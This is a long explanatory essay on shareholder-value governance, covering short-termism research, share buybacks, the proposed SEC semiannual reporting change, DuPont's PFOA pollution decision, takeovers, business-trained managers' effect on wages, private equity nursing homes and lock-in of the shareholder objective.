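Murphy now thinks that he and Jensen relied too heavily on the accuracy of share prices. Even if a price reflects all public information, it can leave out what only insiders know, and the insiders are the executives whose pay depends on the price. He also describes research showing that shares rise sharply when a company beats analysts' quarterly earnings forecasts by a little, but hardly any further when it beats them by a lot. This gives executives with large holdings a strong incentive to beat the forecast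 slightly. The board can't remove that incentive by rewriting a bonus plan, because it comes from the market. Executives know whether they beat the forecast through good work or by adjusting the accounts, but investors may not find out for years.

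## Short-termism: when the share price and long-run value part

Short-termism means giving up long-run value to improve results or the share price soon. For example, an executive who wants to beat a quarterly forecast can legally raise that quarter's profit by postponing a research project or an advertising campaign, without adjusting the accounts.

Many cuts are not short-termist. Suppose a company is considering two research projects, each costing $10 million this year. One will bring in $14 million in five years and the other $18 million. If investors require 8% a year, those sums are worth about $9.5 million and $12.3 million today. Cancelling the weaker project makes shareholders slightly richer, while cancelling the better one costs them $2.3 million. Either cut raises this year's profit by $10 million, so this year's accounts look the same. As Edmans (2019) points out in *The long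 term consequences of short term incentives*, a study may therefore show that an executive's incentives caused a cut without showing that the cut did any long-run damage.

Even shareholders who sell within months gain from a long-term investment if the share price rises when the company makes it, as *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains. People often blame these shareholders for short-termism, but their trading may do harm less directly, by moving prices for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. Investors may then demand a higher return. If they required 13% a year, the $18 million project would be worth less than it costs, and the company would be right, by its shareholders' own standard, to cancel it.

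### Why investors who aren't fooled can still cause it

In the 1980s many economists thought that efficient markets ruled out short-termism. They reasoned that investors would see through inflated earnings, so an executive who sacrificed a good project to inflate them would only lower the share price. Jensen argued in 1986 that short-termism would arise mainly where managers cared too little about the share price. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that it can arise even when investors are perfectly rational, and that it gets worse the more managers care about the current price.

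Suppose investors believe that every company inflates its profit by $5 million a year by skimping on spending that outsiders can't see. If a company honestly reports $100 million, investors will assume it really earned $95 million. Its managers can correct this impression only by inflating profit too. Investors then estimate the company's earnings correctly, but every company has given up worthwhile projects. All of them would be better off if they agreed to stop, but any one company would gain by breaking the agreement.

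In Stein's model, the managers own shares and are about to sell a fraction $\pi$ of them. Let $r$ be the return investors require, and let $\alpha$ be the amount that an extra dollar of earnings today adds to investors' forecast for each later year. The managers will then reject any hidden investment that returns less than $h$, where

$$1+h = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\alpha}{r}\right).$$

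If the managers plan to sell nothing, $h$ equals $r$ and they make the right choices. If $r$ is 10% and $\alpha$ is 0.5, managers about to sell 1% of their shares will require a return of 17%, and those selling 5% will require 45%. These figures are invented, but a small sale can matter this much because an extra dollar of earnings today adds 50 cents to the forecast for every later year, which raises the value of the company by $5.

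Stein notes that $\pi$ can also represent the chance of a takeover that would force managers to sell. Takeovers and share-based pay could therefore both have caused short-termism while discouraging waste. Stein cites a survey published in 1985 of about 500 American and Japanese companies, in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives. Japanese executives, who had little to fear from hostile bidders, ranked it last.

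The model also weakens two popular arguments against the existence of short-termism. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which suggests that investors welcome it. But if managers accept only projects that return 17%, investors will welcome each one even though managers are turning down projects that return 12%. The high share prices of young companies that lose money are also weak evidence against short-termism. Investors learn little about such a company's future from its current earnings, so $\alpha$ is low and its managers gain less by inflating them.

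The result depends on investors being unable to see the sacrifice. They can easily see whether a company is building a factory, but not whether it has started to neglect its customers. Stein therefore expected short-termism to be worst where accounting data were least likely to reveal it.

### What finance chiefs say they would do

One way around this problem is to ask the people who make the decisions. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed another 20. To meet an earnings target, 80% of those surveyed said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value.

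The survey also described a project that would return 16% at a company whose investors required 12%. The project would reduce the quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

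The project is equally good in every row, so the chance that executives pursue it should not depend on the analysts' forecast. The fall from 80% to 59% is what we would expect if executives want to meet the forecast. The last row is more puzzling, because a company that will miss by 50 cents anyway cannot meet the forecast by rejecting the project. Perhaps executives believe that investors punish every further cent, or perhaps they become more cautious in a bad quarter.

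The executives' explanation for their behaviour closely resembles Stein's model. They said investors assume that most companies can find an extra cent or two, and so conclude that a company that misses its forecast by a cent must have hidden problems. Many regarded a small sacrifice of long-run value as the lesser evil. Of the 20 executives interviewed, 15 thought every company would or should make such a sacrifice, as long as it was within accounting rules and not too large.

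Seventy-eight percent of the executives said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother. Edmans and others have quoted this as the percentage who would sacrifice value to meet a target, which was a different question.

Executives were much less willing to admit to changing accounting assumptions. They may have been hiding it, since the survey took place soon after the Enron scandal. But one finance chief offered another explanation, which was that auditors can challenge a company's accounting more easily than a decision to spend less. Other researchers found that companies shifted from adjusting their accounts to cutting spending after Congress tightened the rules in 2002. If so, the reform made reported earnings harder to falsify, but encouraged companies to raise them in a way that may do more harm to the business.

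Only about 10% of the invited executives took part in the survey, and what people say about an imaginary project may differ from what they do. But few would falsely confess to wasting their shareholders' money, and Graham and colleagues suggest that the true figures may be higher. The survey gives little idea of the cost, because the sacrifices executives had in mind were mostly small or moderate.

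### When executives' shares vest

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, looked for the same behaviour in companies' accounts. They used the dates on which executives' shares and options vested, because executives tend to sell some of their holdings once they are free to do so. Boards had mostly fixed these dates several years earlier. Comparing investment with the sales themselves would be misleading, because a chief executive who foresees trouble may both sell shares and cut investment.

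In quarters when unusually large amounts of their equity vested, chief executives sold more shares and their companies' investment grew more slowly. A fairly large increase in vesting (one standard deviation) was associated with $140,000 of extra sales and a fall in the growth of research and capital spending equal to 0.2% of the company's assets, at an annual rate. For a company with $10 billion in assets, that is $20 million a year. The average company in the study invested about nine times that share of its assets, so the effect is noticeable but far from a collapse in investment.

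Two findings suggest that these cuts didn't just eliminate bad projects. The companies didn't become more efficient in other ways, though one might expect that if the chief executives were tightening up the whole business. The cuts were also generally smaller at companies with more large shareholders, who have good reason to look beyond this quarter's earnings. It seems unlikely that boards had scheduled vesting for times when they expected fewer good projects, because that would take remarkable foresight, and the result was much the same when the study used only grants at least two years old.

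The evidence on the share price is more suggestive. Companies were more likely to publish encouraging earnings guidance in these quarters, and chief executives' share sales clustered just after the guidance. Earnings were also more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a small margin, but not by a large one. Edmans and colleagues admit that they can observe how much a company invests but not whether the investment was worthwhile, so the evidence for short-termism is strong but indirect.

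### Buying shares to reach a forecast

A buyback can raise earnings per share without raising profit. Suppose a company earns $198 million in a quarter and has 100 million shares, which trade at $100. Earnings are $1.98 a share, but analysts expected $2.00. The company can reach the forecast by buying back 1 million shares early in the quarter, since $198 million divided by 99 million is $2.00. The buyback costs $100 million and adds two cents to earnings per share. If $100 was a fair price, each remaining share is worth the same as before.

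In *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015) studied what companies give up when they use buybacks to meet earnings forecasts. They calculated what each company would have earned per share without a buyback, then compared companies that would have just missed the forecast with companies that would have just beaten it. The two groups should be similar in most respects, because a difference of a cent or two is weak evidence of a business's quality. The companies that would have just missed were far more likely to make a buyback that raised earnings per share. Over the following year, they also cut investment and employment, and their cash holdings fell.

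Shareholders might still have benefited if the companies had cut their least productive operations. Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues checked this with census data on individual plants in *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* and found that companies made cuts regardless of a plant's productivity. This may be partly because unions made it difficult to shrink the weakest plants first. If so, the executives are somewhat less to blame, but the cuts were no better for the company.

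Investors seem to notice some of this. The CFA Institute's *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (2016) reports that the share price rises as much, on average, when a company needed a buyback to reach its forecast as when it narrowly reached the forecast without one. The rise is smaller if the company cut research or jobs to help pay for the buyback. Meeting the forecast this way is still better for the share price than missing it, so investors' scepticism reduces the temptation to make such cuts but doesn't remove it.

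### Do buybacks starve investment?

Buybacks were fairly rare in America before the 1980s, partly because a company that bought its own shares risked being accused of manipulating the price. In 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b-18, a safe harbour under which it would not treat a company's purchases as manipulation merely because of their timing, price or volume. To qualify, a company must use a single broker on any one day and stay out of the market around the opening and closing of trading. It must also pay no more than the highest independent bid or the latest sale price, and buy no more than a quarter of the shares' average daily volume, apart from some large blocks.

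Buybacks have since grown very large. S&P 500 companies spent $942.5 billion on them in 2024 and about $1 trillion in the twelve months to September 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices.

The economist William Lazonick argued in *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014) that this money should have gone into new products and better-paid workers. He found that the 449 S&P 500 companies that were public throughout 2003 to 2012 spent 54% of their profits on buybacks and 37% on dividends over that period, leaving only 9%. He blamed share-based pay for encouraging executives to spend so much on lifting the share price, and wanted the SEC to abolish the safe harbour.

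Jesse Fried and Charles Wang replied in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (2019) that such figures count money leaving companies but not money coming in. S&P 500 companies paid out 96% of their profits from 2007 to 2016. But public companies also issue shares to investors, employees and the owners of businesses they acquire. Fried and Wang subtracted the value of these shares and included smaller public companies, which tend to raise more than they pay out. They found that net payouts were about 41% of profits. Shareholders who receive cash can also reinvest it, often in younger companies that need it more.

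The 9% looks more alarming than it is because companies subtract research spending and wages before calculating profit. A company that earns $10 million after spending $5 million on research can pay out the whole $10 million without touching its research budget. Fried and Wang's figure also needs care, because shares issued to employees bring in no cash, although they may save the company some salary. And a total for all public companies can't show whether a particular company bought back shares when it should have built a laboratory.

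Studies that compare companies also disagree. Kroen (2021), in *Do myopic firm owners trade off payouts for investment?*, found that after the 1982 reform, companies with more short-termist owners raised their payouts by 1% of total assets and cut investment by the same amount. This is good evidence for Lazonick's view, though such companies may also have had fewer worthwhile projects in the early 1980s. Paul Brockman, Hye Seung Lee and Jesus Salas, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Share repurchases do not discourage investment* (2025), compared companies that bought back shares with public and private companies that had similar opportunities but made no buybacks. They found no sign that buybacks reduced capital spending, research or employment.

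These findings can be reconciled. A mature company with more cash than good projects should return the cash to shareholders, as Jensen urged oil companies to do, and many buybacks probably do this. A buyback rushed through to gain two cents is more likely to displace useful spending. The average effect could then be close to zero even though some buybacks do damage.

### When the share price is too high

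Short-termist executives try to push up the share price. Executives whose company is already badly overvalued have a different problem, because they cannot justify the price by running the company honestly.

Jensen's example in *The Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* was Enron. At its peak the stock market valued the company at about $70 billion, and Jensen guessed that it was really worth about $30 billion. Its managers could have told investors that the price was too high, but the shares would then have fallen by more than half, the managers' options would have become worthless, and shareholders would have been furious. Instead, they tried to produce results that matched the price. Ordinary good management could not more than double the value of the business, so they turned to risky ventures and eventually to false accounts. In Jensen's view, trying to justify the extra $40 billion destroyed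 the $30 billion the company was really worth.

The usual remedies for bad management don't work when a company's shares are overvalued. A hostile bidder can't profit by paying $70 billion for a business worth $30 billion. Stock options make the problem worse, because they give managers more to lose when the price returns to a sensible level. Jensen compared overvalued shares to heroin, because they feel good at first and cause pain later. He thought boards themselves had to refuse to promise growth they couldn't deliver, and tell investors when their expectations were unrealistic.

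Jensen's $30 billion is only an estimate, and others might put Enron's true value much lower. Whatever the exact figure, the argument requires somebody to recognize overvaluation at the time, when the high price itself seems to be evidence that the managers are doing well.

### Would fewer reports help?

If quarterly targets cause short-termism, companies could reduce it by reporting less often. American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) found that investment fell substantially when companies began to report more often.

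In Britain, by contrast, neither introducing mandatory quarterly reports in 2007 nor dropping the requirement in 2014 had much effect on investment, according to Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal's *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*. One reason may be that few companies stopped issuing the reports once they were optional. Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) puts the share at less than 10%. Analysts and investors had come to expect quarterly reports.

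On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting American companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) describes a new Form 10-S, which would replace the quarterly Form 10-Q for companies that made the switch. The agency said this could reduce short-termism, according to The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?*

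Investors mostly dislike the idea. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that 99.5% of the more than 170,000 original comment letters received by 8 August opposed it. People who object to a proposal are more likely to write in, but about 70% of more than 2,500 CFA Institute members also opposed giving companies the choice. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, expects the change to make short-termism worse. Its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) argues that investors would spend more effort guessing how a company was doing, which would make prices more volatile.

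The SEC had not adopted the semi-annual reporting proposal by 24 November 2026. That day, Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), which presented a group of professors' view that the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

Half-yearly reports would remove the reason to postpone a project from March to April, because both months would fall in the same report, but companies would still have a reason to postpone it from June to July. Companies could also keep publishing quarterly results and forecasts voluntarily, and the law professor James Park thinks the forecasts are the real source of short-termism. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022) explains that Park would keep quarterly reports and require companies to publish their own projections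 with the assumptions behind them. Investors might then react less to small surprises.

### How much is lost in total

Private companies have no daily share price, so they should suffer less from short-termism. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared American private companies with public ones of similar size in the same industries. The public companies invested substantially less and increased their investment less when their opportunities improved. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices reacted most strongly to earnings news, which suggests that the stock market was the cause.

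Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*. Using tax returns, which cover a more representative set of companies, they found that public companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research. Companies also shifted investment towards research after going public. Being listed makes it easier to raise money for risky projects, and this advantage may outweigh the pressure to meet forecasts. Neither study can observe the same company as both public and private at the same time, so the results depend heavily on which companies count as comparable.

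Stephen Terry (2023) estimated the cost to the whole economy in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*. Companies that just met analysts' forecasts had slower growth in research spending and later innovated less than companies that just missed, whose executives were paid less. Terry built these patterns into a model of economic growth. In the model, pressure to meet forecasts raises the average company's value by about 1%, because it restrains managers who would otherwise spend too freely. But it also slows economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1%, because other people benefit from a company's research without paying for it. After twenty years, the economy would be about 1% smaller than it would have been without the pressure.

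Terry's result implies that pressure to meet targets benefits shareholders on average but makes society poorer, which complicates the usual complaint about short-termism. The result depends on assumptions about how freely managers would spend without targets and how much research benefits outsiders, and no one can measure either precisely.

Surveys and studies of vesting dates and buybacks together provide strong evidence that executives distort decisions near a forecast or a share sale, because each method has different weaknesses. But those studies concentrate on the moments when the temptation is greatest. Estimates of the total loss also have to include executives' other decisions and the money that stock markets provide for investment. Economists still disagree even about whether public companies invest too little.

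## Costs shifted to workers, customers and the public

A company creates value when a decision brings more gains than losses, counting everyone it affects. It transfers value when some people gain at the expense of others. Both can raise the share price, because investors look only at the cash that shareholders will receive.

Here are three invented ways for a company to save $10 million, with the gains and losses in millions of dollars:

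| Change | Shareholders | Workers | Neighbours | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes less material | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Pays less for the same work | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops treating its waste water | +10 | 0 | −30 | −20 |

Economists often measure the benefits of a takeover with an event study, which compares the movement of the companies' share prices around the announcement with that of the whole market. Even a perfectly accurate event study would show the same $10 million gain for all three changes, because even an accurate share price leaves out harm that the company never has to pay for. Better-informed investors would reduce short-termism a good deal, but they would not solve this problem.

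### Why it could pay DuPont to pollute

DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. Lawsuits later uncovered thousands of the company's internal documents. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses them to reconstruct DuPont's 1984 decision to keep polluting.

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company also knew that the chemical does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In 1981, after a rat study suggested that PFOA could cause birth defects, DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who worked with it. Two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved its female workers away from PFOA but did not tell the authorities or the public. In 1984, it found the chemical in local tap water.

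DuPont executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it with equipment to limit the pollution, or keep using it without that equipment. Stopping would have put profits of $100–200 million a year at risk, and Shapira and Zingales value those profits at about $1.1 billion in 1984 dollars. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all. DuPont did not build the incinerator, and it more than doubled production.

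Shapira and Zingales put the harm at $369 million. They estimated how many extra cases of six diseases PFOA would cause among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, then added up the cost of treatment and $3.6 million for each life lost. The figure is deliberately low and leaves out damage to the environment and to people living further away.

DuPont eventually paid over $1.1 billion, but most of it came decades later. At the 9.8% interest rate of 1984, the main payments were worth far less when the executives made their decision:

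| Payment | Amount ($ million) | Value in 1984 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with local residents, 2005 | 107 | 15 |
| Health study and medical monitoring, 2005 | 350 | 49 |
| Settlement with the federal regulator, 2005 | 16.5 | 2 |
| Settlement of 3,500 lawsuits, 2017 | 670 | 31 |

The total is about $100 million. We can now compare the three options, assuming that the incinerator would have prevented both the harm and the penalties:

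| Option ($ million, 1984 value) | Shareholders, if DuPont escapes penalties | Shareholders, if it pays them | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up PFOA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue with an incinerator | 1,081 | 1,081 | 1,081 |
| Continue without one | 1,100 | 1,000 | 731 |

Even after the penalties, shareholders did far better than if DuPont had given up PFOA. The incinerator would have been better still if executives had known they would be caught. If $p$ is the chance of being caught, skipping the incinerator pays when

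$$18.8 > 100p,$$

which means when $p$ is below about 19%. At a 10% chance, skipping it would have been worth about $9 million to shareholders, at a cost to the neighbours of at least $369 million.

Shapira and Zingales think executives must have put the chance of DuPont's exposure below 19%, because it depended on several unlikely events. A family whose cattle had died found a lawyer through a family connection, and he normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring without proving they were ill. The residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay people $400 each to give blood, which made possible a study of about 65,000 people. If four independent events each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

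This calculation probably underestimates the chance of detection, since it covers only the way DuPont was actually exposed. A whistleblower or another lawyer might have exposed it instead. Better evidence that the risk of detection was low is that companies rarely reported dangerous chemicals. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

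Delay also greatly reduced the present value of the penalties. If DuPont had paid ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and skipping the incinerator would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught was below 7.4%. The company could cause delay itself. In 1991 its executives refused to fund research into the effects of PFOA, deciding to "do the study after we are sued."

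Regulators depended on the companies for evidence, because a 1976 law in effect presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. Executives also faced little threat to their reputations, because by the time the scandal broke, those involved in the 1980s had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the press.

Hart and Zingales's proposal to let shareholders vote on such trade-offs would probably not have protected the river. Shapira and Zingales point out that DuPont had a large shareholder with a lot of money to lose, and that executives would have been unlikely to tell the other shareholders what they knew.

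A board that cared only about long-run shareholder value, and forecast the penalties perfectly, could have made the same choice. The documents do not prove that anyone at the 1984 meeting made this calculation, and the memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. Nor does the case show that shareholder primacy caused the pollution, which began in 1951, when executives still described themselves as balancing many interests.

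### Takeovers as broken promises

Unlike DuPont's neighbours, who had no dealings with the company over PFOA, workers deal with their employer, but many of the promises they rely on are not in any contract. *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) argued that a hostile bidder can profit by breaking these promises.

A machinist who could earn $45,000 a year elsewhere might accept $40,000 while she learns to use machinery that no other company has, because her managers have always paid experienced machinists $55,000. Once she has learned, the company could cut her pay to $45,000 and she would have little reason to leave. If it did this to 1,000 experienced machinists, it would save $10 million a year, which is worth $100 million to investors who require a 10% return. A bidder for the company could use that saving to pay shareholders a large premium without improving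 anything in the factory.

On this theory, shareholders at first want managers who keep their word and are secure in their jobs, because otherwise workers would not learn the machinery. Later, shareholders would gain if the managers' promises were broken, and a hostile takeover lets them break those promises against the managers' wishes. Shleifer and Summers thought that most of the rise in the combined value of the two companies probably came from losses to employees, subcontractors and others, so they rejected event studies as a measure of the wealth that takeovers create.

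In the long run everyone may lose. The next generation of machinists will have heard what happened, and may demand full pay from the start or refuse to learn skills they can't use elsewhere. The company then loses some of the value that trust had made possible.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of anti-takeover laws partly fits this theory, since wages rose at companies that gained protection. But productivity at those companies fell, which suggests that the threat of takeover had kept productivity up as well as holding pay down. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, examined all 62 hostile contests of $50 million or more between 1984 and 1986, and described the takeover wave as a return to corporate specialization. Selling a conglomerate's tyre division to a tyre company can create value without breaking a promise to anyone. Most takeovers probably involved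 both new value and broken promises, and we can't work out how much of each from the premium alone.

### Wages under business-trained managers

Ghoshal feared that business schools were teaching managers to care less about other people, but he had no measurements. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) measured what happens to workers' pay when a chief executive with a business degree replaces one without. They followed about 1,300 listed American companies and 2,366 Danish ones that made this change for the first time, and compared them with companies that never made it but were of similar size and in the same industry and region.

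The labour share is the part of the income a company generates that goes to its workers. Five years after the change, the differences from the comparison companies were:

| Outcome | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per worker | −6% | −3% |
| Labour share | −5 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Return on assets | +1.6 percentage points | +1.5 percentage points |
| Sales, employment and investment | no clear change | no clear change |

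Pay usually did not fall in dollars or kroner, but it grew more slowly. Since the companies did not sell more or become more productive, the shareholders' gain looks much more like a transfer from workers than the result of better management. One drawback was that more workers left, especially the highest paid.

Companies might appoint such managers when they need to cut costs, in which case pay would have suffered under anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues checked this by looking at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died, because the timing of these changes is unlikely to depend on the company's wage bill. They found similar results in these cases.

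A company can still choose what kind of successor to appoint after a retirement, so Acemoglu and colleagues also compared the American companies by the share of their outside directors who had business degrees. Boards with more of these directors were much more likely to choose a business-trained successor, but pay at their companies had not been growing any differently before the retirement. This comparison also showed lower pay after the appointment. The result could be misleading if those directors also pressed the new chief executive to hold down wages, although a board that did so would be acting on much the same ideas.

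In the 2022 version of the study, Acemoglu and colleagues used Danish school records to test whether business schools change managers or simply attract people who would have paid low wages anyway. Teenagers tend to copy slightly older students, so the test looked at pupils with similar grades who had been one year ahead at the same school. A student was more likely to study business if more of those older pupils had done so. Managers whose choice of degree reflected this influence went on to pay about 3.9% less, which suggests that most of the effect came from the education. The test assumes that the older pupils did not affect the managers' later behaviour in any other way, and Acemoglu and colleagues said it needed support from other methods.

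They also found that when foreign demand for a Danish company's products rose, managers without business degrees shared the gain with workers. A 10% rise in profit per worker went with a rise in wages of about 1.1%. Under business-trained managers, wages did not respond. When demand fell, both kinds of manager behaved alike, presumably because wages are hard to cut.

These results fit the idea that business schools taught managers to put shareholders first, but the schools also taught them to run lean companies, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two lessons. The American estimate for the labour share is also less reliable than the one for pay, because the labour share was already declining before the new managers arrived.

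### Nursing homes and quality that customers cannot see

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit a few years later. These companies have no daily share price, but their managers face strong pressure to increase the owners' returns. According to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021), private equity's share of American nursing homes grew from under 1% in 2005 to 9% in 2015.

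In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 4.2 million short-stay nursing home patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Between 2000 and 2017, private equity firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in the data. The researchers counted the patients who died during their stay or within 90 days after it.

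In a simple before-and-after comparison, deaths rose by about 2% after a purchase. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, who would be expected to die less often. Gupta and colleagues therefore used distance as an instrument, something that affects which home a patient enters but is not otherwise connected to their chance of dying. People usually choose a nearby home, and those who lived closer to one owned by private equity did not appear to be sicker or healthier than others.

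Some invented numbers show how this works. Among patients living close to a private equity home, 40% go there and 15.3% die. Among those living further away, 20% go there and 15.0% die. If distance matters only through the choice of home, a difference of 20 percentage points in who goes there has produced a difference of 0.3 points in deaths. The effect of going there is therefore

$$\frac{15.3 - 15.0}{0.40 - 0.20} = 1.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

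Gupta and colleagues estimated that going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the death rate by 11% relative to the average, or between one and two extra deaths per hundred patients. Their method directly measures the effect only on patients whose choice of home depends on distance, but a further analysis estimated a similar average effect across all patients, with small benefits for some.

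After a purchase, nursing assistants spent 3% fewer hours on each patient. These assistants help patients move about and keep them clean, which reduces infections. The homes hired more registered nurses, whose work is more medical, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mostly among patients at lower risk, who rely more on the assistants.

In an ordinary business, worse service drives customers away and so hurts the owners. But nursing home patients may be confused or in pain, and they mostly go to the closest home. Earlier research found that they hardly respond to published quality ratings. The government also provides about 75% of a typical home's revenue, so patients often don't pay for their own care. A home that spends less on nursing assistants can therefore keep most of its income. Strong financial incentives reduced the quality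 of care, much as they led Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder to skimp on quality that the homeowner couldn't check. Quality fell most in homes that relied more heavily on Medicare.

Other studies are less damning. One study, of five chains in Ohio, found little evidence that quality worsened, though it did not look at deaths. Another found that private equity improved staffing where homes faced more competition but reduced it where they faced less. Gupta and colleagues also warn that banning private equity purchases might discourage people from opening new homes. They expect private equity owners would behave better if the government paid for good results.

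Private equity also has a better record in other industries. In a 2014 study, Steven Davis and co-authors found that productivity rose after buyouts, and Gupta and colleagues list the study among several that found benefits. If a new owner closes a factory where an hour's work produces $40 of goods and moves the orders to one where it produces $60, there is more to share, although workers at the first factory may still lose their jobs. Productivity is therefore better evidence of created value than the share price, provided somebody has measured quality. A nursing home that looks after the same number of patients with fewer assistants also appears more productive, even if its care has got worse.

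### How much of the stock market's rise was a transfer?

Shares can become more valuable because the economy produces more, because shareholders receive a larger part of what it produces, or because investors accept a lower return. If output grows by 50% and the part going to shareholders rises from 10% to 15%, total payouts rise to 2.25 times their old level. The value of the shares rises by the same factor if the required return and expected growth stay the same. Higher output and the larger part going to shareholders contribute equally to this increase, since each multiplies the value by 1.5.

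Acemoglu and colleagues report that the 2019 version of *How the Wealth Was Won*, by Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson, attributed 44% of the increase in the American stock market's value between 1989 and 2017 to a shift of income from workers to shareholders. On this estimate, a large part of the market's rise did not reflect higher production. Workers did not necessarily become poorer in absolute terms, since their income can rise even as their share of a growing output falls.

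The 44% covers every cause of the shift, and shareholder primacy is only one possible cause. In American private business outside farming, the labour share fell from about 65% in the 1980s to below 60%. Automation can reduce it by giving machines work that people used to do. Trade can also reduce it if companies move work abroad, or threaten to, to hold down wages. Weaker unions have less power to demand a share of the profits, and companies with market power can raise prices without raising pay.

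The labour share can fall without any company changing how it treats its workers. Suppose one company pays out 70% of its income in wages and a more efficient rival pays out 50%. If their incomes are equal, their combined labour share is 60%. If the rival grows until it earns three-quarters of their combined income, that share drops to 55%.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the spread of business-trained managers explains about a fifth of the American decline. The proportion of listed companies' employees who worked under such managers rose 20 percentage points, from 35% in 1989 to 55% in 2016. Multiplying that rise by an effect of 5 points gives 1 point, out of a total decline of roughly 5. The calculation assumes that private companies changed in the same way, which the American data can't show. In Denmark the proportion grew less, from 16% in 1997 to 24% in 2009, and by the same method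 the spread of these managers explains only 7% of the decline.

These causes also affect one another. Acemoglu and colleagues found that business-trained managers in Denmark reduced pay about twice as much in industries dominated by a few companies. This is probably because those companies had more profit to share. Some of the decline may therefore have required both market power and managers unwilling to share the profit from it.

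## Lock-in: what holds the objective in place

Shareholder value has outlasted the hostile takeovers that did most to establish it, as well as decades of complaints about short-termism and the burdens that companies shift onto other people. It may have lasted because it works better than the alternatives. It may also be locked in, meaning that it persists because switching is difficult or expensive, even if a better arrangement is available. Lock-in differs from habit. An office that meets on Mondays out of habit can move the meeting with one email, but a driver who alone switches to the other side of the road will crash, however good the reasons for switching.

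Three questions help tell these explanations apart. Has the arrangement lasted after its original cause disappeared? Do people inside it want a change they cannot make alone? Do those who deviate end up worse off?

Shareholder value has clearly outlasted the takeover wave, but that isn't enough to show lock-in, because an objective that works well would have lasted too. A penalty for deviating would show that more than habit keeps companies from changing, but a company that adopts a worse objective should also expect to suffer for it. The most informative question is therefore whether companies would prefer a different objective if they could all change together, though it is also the hardest to answer.

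### The case that shareholder value won on merit

In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), Hansmann and Kraakman wrote that there was "no longer any serious competitor" to the view that corporate law should aim mainly at long-term shareholder value. They held this view because they thought companies served society best if managers answered only to shareholders, while contracts and regulation protected everyone else, not because they thought shareholders mattered more than other people.

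Hansmann and Kraakman argued that the rival models had failed. The collapse of the conglomerates discredited the American idea of trusting managers to balance interests. In Germany, workers elect half of the supervisory board of every large company, but Hansmann and Kraakman thought that workers' interests vary too much for them to govern a company well. State direction of industry, as in postwar France and Japan, lost its appeal after Japanese companies began to struggle in 1989. Companies run for shareholders could also raise money more cheaply and were quicker to abandon bad investments, so Hansmann and Kraakman expected these companies to dominate new industries.

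Part of their evidence was that the American economy had recently done better than those of Germany, Japan and France. They were writing at the end of the 1990s boom, when American companies looked strong. They admitted that many people had drawn the opposite conclusion fifteen years earlier, but answered that American companies were still run for their managers then, so the earlier comparison had not tested shareholder value.

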